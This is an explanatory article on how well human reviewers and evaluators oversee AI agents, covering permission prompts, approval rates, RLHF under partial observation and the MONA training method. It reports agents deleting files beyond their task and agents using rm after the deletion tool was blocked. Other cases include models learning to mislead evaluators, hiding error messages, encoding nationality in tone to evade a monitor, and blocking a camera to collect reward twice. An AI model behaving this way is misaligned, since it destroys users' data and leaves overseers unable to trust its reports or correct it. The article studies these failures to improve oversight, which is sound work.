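# Can human reviewers judge an AI agent's actions against the goals behind them?

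## What a reviewer must know before approving an agent's action

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents ask a person for permission before some of these actions, and many hand over finished work for a person to accept or send back. This person, the reviewer, is one of the main safeguards on agents in everyday use. The safeguard depends on what the reviewer knows, because a person can approve an action without clearly understanding what the task was for or what the action will do.

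Most current agents consist of a large language model and a harness, the ordinary program around it. The model produces text, some of which takes the form of tool calls, structured requests to do things such as read a file or run a command. The harness executes each call and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that a session can repeat this loop hundreds of times. When a call needs approval, the harness displays it and waits for the reviewer's decision before executing it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software design, describes such a review as pausing the action, showing the reviewer some context, recording the decision and resuming accordingly. It is hard to decide what context is enough for the reviewer.

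### A request to delete a folder

Suppose a freelance video editor's laptop is almost out of storage, and the editor tells an agent to "free up disk space". The agent checks the folder sizes and finds 60 gigabytes in a folder named `old_exports`. It asks to run `rm -rf ~/Videos/old_exports`, and the editor can answer yes or no.

The instruction is the four words she typed. Her goal is a laptop with enough free space to work and every file she still needs left in place. She did not write down the second part, and people seldom do. The proposed action is the command, and its effect depends on what is on the drive when it runs. Because `rm` bypasses the recycle bin, the command would permanently delete 60 gigabytes of files. In this example, they include the only copy of a film that a client has not yet collected.

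The command carries out the instruction, but "Free up disk space" is underspecified, meaning that it fits several outcomes and the owner wants only some of them. Emptying caches or moving the exports to an external drive would also satisfy it. A reviewer cannot tell from the instruction or the command whether another copy of the film exists.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar case in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They casually asked four agent products to tidy a directory containing two junk files, two project files, and `.env.old`, which held the only copy of some production credentials. Three of the four products deleted the credentials. The paper defines an action as overreach if the request does not explicitly or implicitly permit it and it either changes something or reads from a place listed as sensitive. An agent can therefore complete the task as worded and overreach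 in the same command.

Such cases also happen outside the laboratory. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. In 76 of them, the agent pursued the wrong goal, for instance by deleting files the user had asked it to archive. In 50, the agent had the right task but applied it too broadly. For example, one user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project code. Of the cases with a clear outcome, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. People post such reports because something went wrong, so the counts show what kinds of failures occur but are poor evidence of how common they are.

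### The four things behind an informed yes

To approve the deletion on good grounds, the owner needs to know the goal, the exact action, its consequences, and how those consequences would help or hinder the goal.

A reviewer needs to know the goal because the same command can be right for one owner and ruinous for another. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about how they answer permission requests. They conclude that a developer has to assess both what an operation will do and whether it fits the task. Among the 107 respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 69.2% were less willing to allow file deletion than other requests, and 67.3% were less willing to allow an action that did not match the task. One interviewee, whose agent had asked to delete the C drive, responds to deletion requests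 by asking, "why do you want to delete this?" A reviewer hardly needs the answer for a C drive, since almost no task calls for deleting one, but the decision to delete `old_exports` depends entirely on it.

A reviewer needs to know the exact action because small differences in a command can have enormous effects. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues gathered, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` but did not escape the character. The shell reads an unescaped tilde as the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a similar fault in July 2026, when GPT-5.6, running in the coding agent Codex, tried to redefine the variable `$HOME` as a temporary directory and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This happened mostly where users had given the agent full access without a sandbox or automated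 review. A reviewer who saw only a summary such as "remove temporary directory" would have had no reason to object.

A reviewer can see the exact command and still not know its consequences. Approval requests generally show commands and leave the reader to work out what will happen to the files. Zhong and colleagues call this problem "uninformative approval" and count it in 31 of their reports. Their plainest example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The disk-space command is easier to read, but the owner would want to know what is in the folder, when she last opened it and whether a backup exists.

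A reviewer must also understand how the action's consequences affect the goal, which she can miss even if she knows everything else. Suppose the folder holds nothing of value but is on a second drive, listed under the same Videos heading. Deleting it frees 60 gigabytes there, but the full drive stays full. In another case, the owner might know that the deletion is permanent and that she owes a client a film, but not connect the two because the folder's name contains the word "old".

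A reviewer doesn't need perfect knowledge. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) requires only that an overseer know enough to achieve the relevant objectives, and for the video editor one fact about backups might be enough. A different action can also reduce how much she needs to know. If the agent proposed moving the folder to the recycle bin, she could undo a mistaken approval with a few clicks, though the move would free no space until she emptied the bin.

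Reviewers also need more than the facts on the screen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates three conditions for successful monitoring: the information must be available, the person must notice it, and the person must interpret it correctly. The attention needed to notice information tends to decline after many similar requests (approval fatigue). Interpreting it correctly takes skill, because a reviewer who does not know that `rm` bypasses the recycle bin can read the whole command and still expect to get the folder back.

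### Why people rely on approval

Approval lets a person judge an irreversible action before the agent takes it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, recommend asking for confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. They consider logging and a later check tolerable for low-risk navigation. By that standard, the agent needs approval for the deletion but not for measuring the folders.

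The other reason is that if a person approved the step, someone can answer for it, and some laws require human oversight partly for that purpose. But responsibility has its own conditions. Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers are effective if they have the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge, control over their own conduct (including their attention) and fitting intentions. They hold that the first three together make a person morally responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than participants who had one. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. An owner who approves deleting `old_exports` because of the folder's name is in roughly that position.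 She has consented, but her consent is very little evidence of whether the deletion was a good idea.

### Before the work, during it and after it

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) divides developers' supervision of agents into setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing its output. During this process, a person may explicitly approve or reject the plan before work starts (plan approval), a single step before it runs (action approval), or the finished work (result review).

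A misunderstanding of the goal is easiest to correct at plan approval, before the agent has acted. If the agent proposes to "clear caches, then delete old video exports", the owner can strike out the second item. But a plan may depend on assumptions it doesn't state. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners about reviewing agents' plans. One had seen a plan fail because of a network constraint recorded only in another team's wiki, and another said that some constraints exist only "in someone's head". Half of the ten had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work later or expected to inspect the result. That is reasonable for code under version control, but not for deleting video files. An agent may also depart from the plan it got approved. One interviewee had watched an agent explain the requirements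 correctly and then leave them out of the implementation.

When approving an individual action, the reviewer sees the actual command at the last moment when a refusal can prevent its effect, but often sees little of what came before or what will follow. Refusing one command also may not stop the agent from reaching the same result another way. Zhong and colleagues report that agents blocked from using the built-in deletion tool used the shell command `rm` for the same purpose.

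Result review examines what happened rather than what somebody predicted. For the video editor it comes too late, and it may not alert her, since 60 gigabytes of free space looks like success and a missing file is hard to notice. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. Their remedy is a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes in a staging area until the user commits them, so the user can review the real effects while they are still reversible. This works for deletions and overwrites but not for a password the agent has already read.

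Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that some effects of an agent's actions do not appear in the finished work. For example, an agent can read a secret file while writing code that contains no trace of this. Their survey of 203 developers suggests that care in reviewing code does not carry over to approving actions. Of the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other respondents, 67% did so, but the difference was not statistically significant.

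### Reviewing someone else's task

So far the owner of the laptop has also been the reviewer. Gaube and colleagues treat using a system and overseeing it as separate roles, though one person may hold both, and *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) also notes that a system's operator may not be its overseer. If the deletion request goes to an IT administrator at the editor's company, the administrator has only the four-word instruction, the command and a folder name that suggests rubbish. The editor knows the unwritten part of the goal, and she knows about the client and the film. She might have recognised the danger from the folder name alone, even if she had never thought to mention it in the instruction.

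The administrator knows less than she does about the goal, but not necessarily about everything else. He probably knows better than she does what `rm -rf` does and whether last night's backup ran. Together they know enough to make the decision, but only he receives the request, and unless he asks her, he judges the action against his own guess at the goal.

### Two ways of being wrong

A reviewer can approve a harmful proposal or refuse a harmless one. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong proposals that the reviewer refuses. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden proposals that the reviewer approves, so it equals one minus the catch rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless proposals that the reviewer refuses, and it must be measured separately because the other two rates don't include harmless proposals.

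Take 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A reviewer who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%, and the disk stays full. One who approves everything is right 900 times out of 1,000 and catches nothing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, makes the point about tests of checking: one that scores only the errors caught "rewards suspicion". It borrows two measures from signal detection theory. With catch rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*,

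*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

*c* = −½ [Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)]

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The first measure, *d′*, is the ability to tell harmful from harmless. The second, *c*, is the leaning towards yes or no, and lower values mean a readier refusal.

Suppose one reviewer refuses 80 of the 100 harmful requests and 90 of the 900 harmless ones, while a second refuses 95 of the harmful requests and 285 of the harmless ones. Both have a *d′* of about 2.12, so they distinguish harmful from harmless requests equally well. The second refuses 15 more harmful requests because they are more inclined to refuse in general (*c* is about −0.58, against 0.22 for the first), which also leads them to refuse 195 more harmless ones.

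Whether that is a good trade depends on the stakes. If we count only the harm from mistakes, then under the theory, a reviewer should refuse when the evidence is more than β times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one. β is the ratio of harmless to harmful requests, multiplied by how bad a needless refusal is relative to a missed harm. In this example there are nine harmless requests for every harmful one. If losing the film is 900 times as bad as a needless refusal, β is 0.01, and the owner should refuse on faint suspicion. For clearing a browser cache, where the two mistakes are about equally bad, β is 9, so refusal requires much stronger evidence. A reviewer who does not know the consequences of an action cannot set this threshold sensibly, even if they are good at spotting odd commands.

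Measuring both errors requires an experiment with both harmless and harmful requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a study of approval screens, had each participant judge six benign and six malicious requests. With so few requests, a participant may refuse all six malicious ones, which gives a catch rate of 1, for which Φ⁻¹ is infinite. The usual correction adds a half to the number caught and one to the total, giving 6.5 out of 7, or about 0.93. An even split also makes malicious requests far more common than they presumably are in ordinary work, and people may well check more carefully when half the requests are malicious than when they see one a month.

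## The robot hand that only seemed to grasp: human approval as a training signal

In the disk-space example, the editor's answer decides whether one command runs. Approval can also have a more lasting effect, because developers often train agents on people's judgements, which makes highly rated behaviour more common. Researchers usually call a reviewer in this role an evaluator. When an evaluator approves something by mistake, training makes the agent more likely to do it again.

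The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes how OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human judgements of short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the video. The evaluators were watching a flat image and could not easily tell how far the hand was from the object. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

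### How a choice between two clips becomes a reward

The robot learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives a number called a reward. An algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) so that the agent collects more reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a good formula for the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore trained a neural network to learn the reward from people's choices.

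The method is a loop. The policy starts random and produces some behaviour. A program picks two clips, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to an evaluator, who chooses the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A second network, the reward predictor, adjusts to fit all the choices so far. The reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the policy to earn more predicted reward, the changed policy produces new clips, and the evaluator compares those.

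The predictor assigns a reward to each moment of behaviour. If *R*(A) is the total over clip A and *R*(B) the total over clip B, the predicted chance that the evaluator prefers A is

*P*(A over B) = exp *R*(A) / (exp *R*(A) + exp *R*(B))

Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the predictor to give high probability to the choices evaluators made. The researchers also assumed that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, which allows for slips that tend to cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. This assumption does not help with the robot hand, because everyone who watches the same flat image is likely to make the same mistake.

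Evaluators needed to judge less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, and the predictor scored the rest. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience. Relying on the predictor makes the method practical, but it also spreads an evaluator's mistake to behaviour that no person reviewed.

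The hand's trick could have started when the evaluator compared two early clips, one where the hand happened to drift in front of the object and one where it waved about in empty space, and preferred the first. The predictor would then give more reward to that position, the policy would move the hand there more often, and later clips would show refined versions of the same behavior. A real grasp is harder to discover and looks no better on camera, so it would get no extra reward. The robot doesn't need any representation of the evaluator for this to happen.

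Collecting new feedback during training corrects some errors of this kind. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. An evaluator who sees such a volley can mark it down. But new clips of the robot hand come from the same camera as the old ones, so the evaluator still can't tell whether it is grasping the object. The researchers faced a milder version of this problem in their benchmark tasks, which normally penalise a robot for using large turning forces. They removed the penalty because evaluators can't see those forces in a video, although a robot's owner would still care about them because they can wear out the motors.

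### Scoring what the evaluator believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a general theory of partial observation, the condition of an evaluator who sees only part of what happened. Let *s* stand for everything that happens in one run of a task, and *G*(*s*) for what that run is really worth to the evaluator. She sees only *O*(*s*), which might be a video or a log, and has to infer the rest. *B*(*s′* | *O*(*s*)) is the probability she then gives to each run *s′* that could have taken place. Her score for the run is the average worth of the possible runs, weighted by these probabilities:

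*G_obs*(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s′* | *O*(*s*)) × *G*(*s′*), summed over all *s′*

A policy π produces some runs more often than others, so the score it earns on average is

*J_obs*(π) = Σ *P*(*s* | π) × *G_obs*(*s*), summed over all *s*

The policy's true value, *J*(π), is the same average with *G* in place of *G_obs*. Ordinary training treats the evaluator's choices as if she had seen everything. Lang and colleagues prove that if comparisons are unlimited and observations contain no randomness, this training favours whichever policy has the highest *J_obs*.

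Suppose an agent installs software and succeeds 70% of the time. A working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0. If the agent's log always ends in an accurate confirmation or error message, the evaluator knows the outcome. The average score is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, which is also the true average value.

Now suppose the agent suppresses the installer's messages. Every log is then clean, and the evaluator takes a clean log to mean a 90% chance of success. Each run scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so the policy also scores 0.9, although it still succeeds only 70% of the time. Training would favour hiding the messages. It would also stop improving the installations, because the score would be 0.9 even if only one in ten worked.

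The evaluator overestimates each failed run by 0.9, and since 30% of runs fail, her average overestimation is 0.27. She underestimates each successful run by 0.1, which averages 0.07 over all runs. The difference between the two, 0.20, is the gap between the score and the true value, and the same relation holds for every policy:

*J_obs*(π) − *J*(π) = average overestimation − average underestimation

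Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two failures, both relative to a reference policy. In deceptive inflation, the average overestimation and the score are both higher. Hiding the messages is an example, since it raises the overestimation from 0 to 0.27 and the score from 0.7 to 0.9. In overjustification, the average underestimation and the true value are both lower, which means the agent gives up something of value to make a better impression. The researchers compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

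In a numerical example of overjustification, an agent's log normally reports errors and stays blank after a success. A distrustful evaluator takes a blank log to mean a 40% chance of success, so the agent's work, which is worth 0.7, scores only 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The agent can prove its successes by printing every detail of every installation, but suppose that having to read all this output lowers the value of each run to the evaluator by 0.1. The true value then falls from 0.7 to 0.6 while the score rises from 0.28 to 0.6, so training would favour the long logs.

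The main theorem applies when no policy has both the best score and the highest true value. The policy with the best score must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one. Moving from the truly best policy to the one with the best score raises the score and lowers the true value, so the gap between score and true value grows. By the equation above, that gap can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. The theorem does not require the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

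Lang and colleagues illustrate the theory with an agent that installs graphics software and can add `2>/dev/null` to a command, which discards its error messages. Whether this raises the agent's score depends on how suspicious the evaluator is of an empty log. In tests with a simulated evaluator, the agent switched from hiding errors to honest logging at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted. But more suspicion does not always help, as the long logs show. The evaluator needs an accurate idea of how the agent behaves. If she knew its policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, the score would equal the true value, though the researchers consider this unrealistic.

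Another approach is to make the training algorithm account for what the evaluator cannot see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed to find the best policy. The adapted version found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the feedback did not contain enough information. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no comparison could reveal how much she minds the suppression. The method also requires knowing what she believes when she sees each log. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which notes that ordinary training uses a wrong model of the evaluator, addresses that problem.

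These examples are very small, and they leave out the important complication that agents also write their own accounts of what they did. But the basic structure is common, and it underlies a well-known thought experiment about a guarded vault. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies Lang and colleagues' result to agents whose evaluators may lack the time or capacity to assess everything the agents did, so that part of the record is effectively hidden from them.

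### Persuasive answers and hurried evaluators

Christiano and colleagues' loop, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard way to train language models. The predictor is now usually called a reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes models better at their tasks or only better at convincing people.

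They used two tasks. In one, a model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one that imitated human judgements of such arguments and a general one built from public votes on chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded code that passed each problem's two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

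The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the models' work from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The reviewers had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run and test. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
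|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training than before. The last column is the unsafe approval rate, and subtracting it from 100% gives the catch rate, which fell in programming from about 70% to 52%. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than a coin toss would have. Laziness does not explain this, since they used the full three minutes both times on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's work in programming (558 seconds against 540).

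Wen and colleagues also looked at how training changed the wrong answers. The reading model's invented evidence became more convincing, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The coding model's faulty programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which those programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests for the problem, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. But the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the earlier one failed the first.

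This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It used small models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder, with about seven billion parameters each, and later work has found serious problems with the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code for the reading task and found that the reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument. Without the passage, they had no way to assess whether an answer was correct. The language model did receive the passage, but in a version so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, so it had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

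Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They still did not see the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell, so the missing text does not fully explain the earlier result. They did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment, although they found that its training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

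Wen and colleagues said that the limits on information were part of the design, since real evaluators often cannot check long texts either. That fairly describes many evaluators, but the limits make the experiment weak evidence about normal training, in which developers would try to give the reward model the text it needs. The experiment is better evidence about a judge who cannot check the facts and can only reward arguments that sound right, much as the robot's evaluators could only reward a hand that appeared to be grasping.

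Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk, and say that production systems trained on users' own ratings have already learned to mislead people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in an experiment. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, up 48% on the baseline. On a test set in a marketplace setting, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces another form of the problem, uncritical agreement with the user, to the preference data, and gives conditions under which a bias in the reward carries over into the model's behaviour. The later work supports the mechanism Wen and colleagues described, but not the size of the effect they reported.

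### Approving the step instead of the outcome

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, had proposed a different use of approval in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* contrasts it with the goal-directed machines that most thinking about AI safety had focused on, which choose whatever action they expect to achieve their objective. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer, after careful thought, would rate each possible action, and takes the one with the highest expected rating.

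If the video editor's agent had the goal of freeing space, it would favour whichever action freed the most gigabytes. An approval-directed version would estimate how she would rate clearing the caches, moving the exports and deleting them, so she would not need to list in advance everything she wants to keep. Christiano expected such agents to offer most of the benefits of goal-directed ones while being easier to specify and more tolerant of errors. Their weakness is that an agent may have information its overseer lacks. If the editor has forgotten about the client's film, she might rate the deletion highly even after careful thought.

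In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a closely related idea into a training method. The method targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would not want, and particularly cases where the agent sets up the trick in one step and collects the reward in a later one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes such tricks worth learning because it credits each action with the rewards that follow:

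credit for a step = its own reward + expected rewards of all later steps

MONA replaces the later rewards with a forecast:

credit for a step = its own reward + the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be

The overseer here is the person or model that supplies the reward. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but it learns only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

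Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Any valid set of tests earns a reward of 1, and the program earns the share of tests it passes. The program passes all the tests if they are trivial, for a total of 2, but only 60% if they are demanding, for a total of 1.6. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the whole total, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, both kinds of tests earn 1 for being valid, and if the overseer forecasts that demanding tests will be even slightly more useful, the agent learns to write those.

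Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but too simple, and programs that received high rewards but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA received less reward but wrote better programs. Both versions received the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the model was already good at such problems and the researchers had to prompt it to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

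In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. With MONA, changing the nationality made almost no difference to the decisions.

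A third experiment resembles the robot hand case. In a small grid world, an agent has to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can get both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the data that the original team had released and found that the ordinarily trained agent used this trick in 91.5% of runs, while the MONA agent never did.

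### What MONA costs and what it still requires

MONA can prevent a multi-step trick that the overseer would not recognise, because the later reward does not reinforce the earlier steps. This is its main advantage over a monitor, which has to detect the bad behaviour. MONA removes the incentive for such tricks, but a model might still carry one out because of other parts of its training.

MONA also prevents the agent from learning good strategies whose value the overseer fails to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood how good it was only after the game. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. The researchers therefore advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring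 would be enough.

Much also depends on where the forecast comes from. It is safest for the overseer to predict how she would finish the task herself and approve only the steps that would help her do so, but this rules out many good plans. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for her to predict how useful a step will be if the agent carries on, without watching what it does next. At the other extreme, she could let the agent finish and base her approval on the result, but that would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning. In the loan experiment, the researchers tried a compromise in which they had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the forecast. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries.

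This puts MONA at odds with *RLHS* (2025), which has people give feedback after seeing simulated consequences of an AI's advice, because they mispredict how that advice will turn out for them. Hindsight does help if a person cannot tell in advance whether advice is good. But feedback based on outcomes also rewards an agent for influencing the outcomes that people see, and Farquhar and colleagues regard that as the greater danger for very capable systems. Which method is better depends on whether the agent can tamper with the evidence, for example by blocking a camera. A result is worth waiting for only if the agent cannot do so.

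Nobody has yet shown that a realistic overseer can make good enough forecasts. The original grid-world experiment used a perfect forecast, computed from a policy that already behaved well, and the method tolerated some added noise. Heath replaced it with forecasts that a program had learned from examples. The best version never used the camera trick, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs, compared with 99.9% for the perfect forecast. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original, and they mostly failed to do anything useful, so the absence of the trick is weak evidence that learned forecasts prevent it.

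MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could have written code that recognised the expected tests and returned the right answer to each. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the agent still has an incentive to make an overseer think that an action will turn out well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise warns that a highly powerful agent could exploit this kind of approval. The researchers advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, but concede that this may severely constrain very capable systems.

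Small steps help only if the overseer can see what each one does. An overseer watching the robot hand through the original camera might well have predicted that moving in front of the object was progress towards a grasp, and MONA would then have rewarded the movement. The white lines addressed the actual problem, her inability to judge depth. Deleting `old_exports` is also a single step, and an editor who does not remember the film would predict that it will help.

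## Permission prompts in coding agents

The video editor had to judge one deletion, but a programmer using a coding agent may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day. Much of the evidence on how people answer these prompts comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic also sells the automated review it compares with human approval, so the design of its comparisons matters.

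### What a prompt shows and leaves out

Anthropic's documentation shows a typical Claude Code prompt. Under the heading "Bash command", the prompt gives the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test` and a note that the command requires approval. The user can approve the command once, approve it and stop future prompts for commands that start with `npm test`, approve it and switch to automated review, or refuse it.

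The permission prompt shows the reviewer the exact command, but the agent writes the description of it. What `npm test` or `python3 setup.py` does depends on a script that the prompt doesn't show. The prompt also leaves out which files will change, whether the user could undo the changes, and what the user asked for. The user will remember a request made a minute ago, but after an hour away may have to scroll back to work out what the command is for.

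Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, a routine command that compiles a program. If the project depends on a malicious package, the build can run a script that reads the user's SSH key (a credential for logging in to other computers) and changes the user's shell settings. But showing the user more code doesn't necessarily help. In another of their examples, Codex was given the task of replacing one word in a file and asked the user to approve a dense script that also checked whether the file existed and searched it afterwards. Codex also offered to stop asking for approval of `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite other files too.

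A Claude Code user can attach a comment when answering a permission prompt. If the user approves the action, the agent receives the comment only after the action has run. A reviewer therefore has to refuse a deletion in order to ask "why do you want to delete this?" before it happens.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected. These include the 31 cases of uninformative approval and 80 in which users had let the agent act without asking, with some reports involving both. The researchers think the two problems are connected, because people who receive many uninformative prompts start to allow everything.

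### Why an approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August, they approved 97% of prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented to them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that many people approve commands by reflex.

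That may be true, but the approval rate cannot establish it. Suppose people answer 100,000 prompts, of which 1% are dangerous, and refuse 3,000. Three very different kinds of reviewer could produce this result:

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands refused | Dangerous commands approved | Harmless commands refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every dangerous command | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 97% |
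| Catches 13.6% of them | 136 | 864 | 2,864 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% at random | 30 | 970 | 2,970 | 97% |

Refusing a harmless command isn't necessarily a mistake, since the user may want the agent to do something else. To tell these reviewers apart, we would have to know which commands were dangerous. The approval rate gives only an upper limit on the share of dangerous commands they caught. If 5% of the commands were dangerous, people who refused 3% of all commands could catch at most 60% of the dangerous ones.

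The example also shows how a poor reviewer could feel competent. The reviewer who catches 13.6% of the harmful commands approves 97,000 commands, and 99.1% of those are harmless, so this person would have no reason from ordinary experience to slow down.

Another weakness of the comparison with plans is that users can reject a plan just to revise it. According to Anthropic's documentation, they can tell Claude what to change and have it continue planning. Many of the rejections in the 39% figure may therefore have come from people who were broadly happy with the plan. The figure is some evidence that users read plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous one.

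The 97% figure covers only commands that produced a prompt, and many commands never do. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

### A planted dangerous command

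Anthropic measured the catch rate by planting commands it knew to be dangerous. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

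Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated review, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed. It follows that both caught 137 commands and both missed 110. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

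The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts by then may have been clicking through prompts faster from the start.

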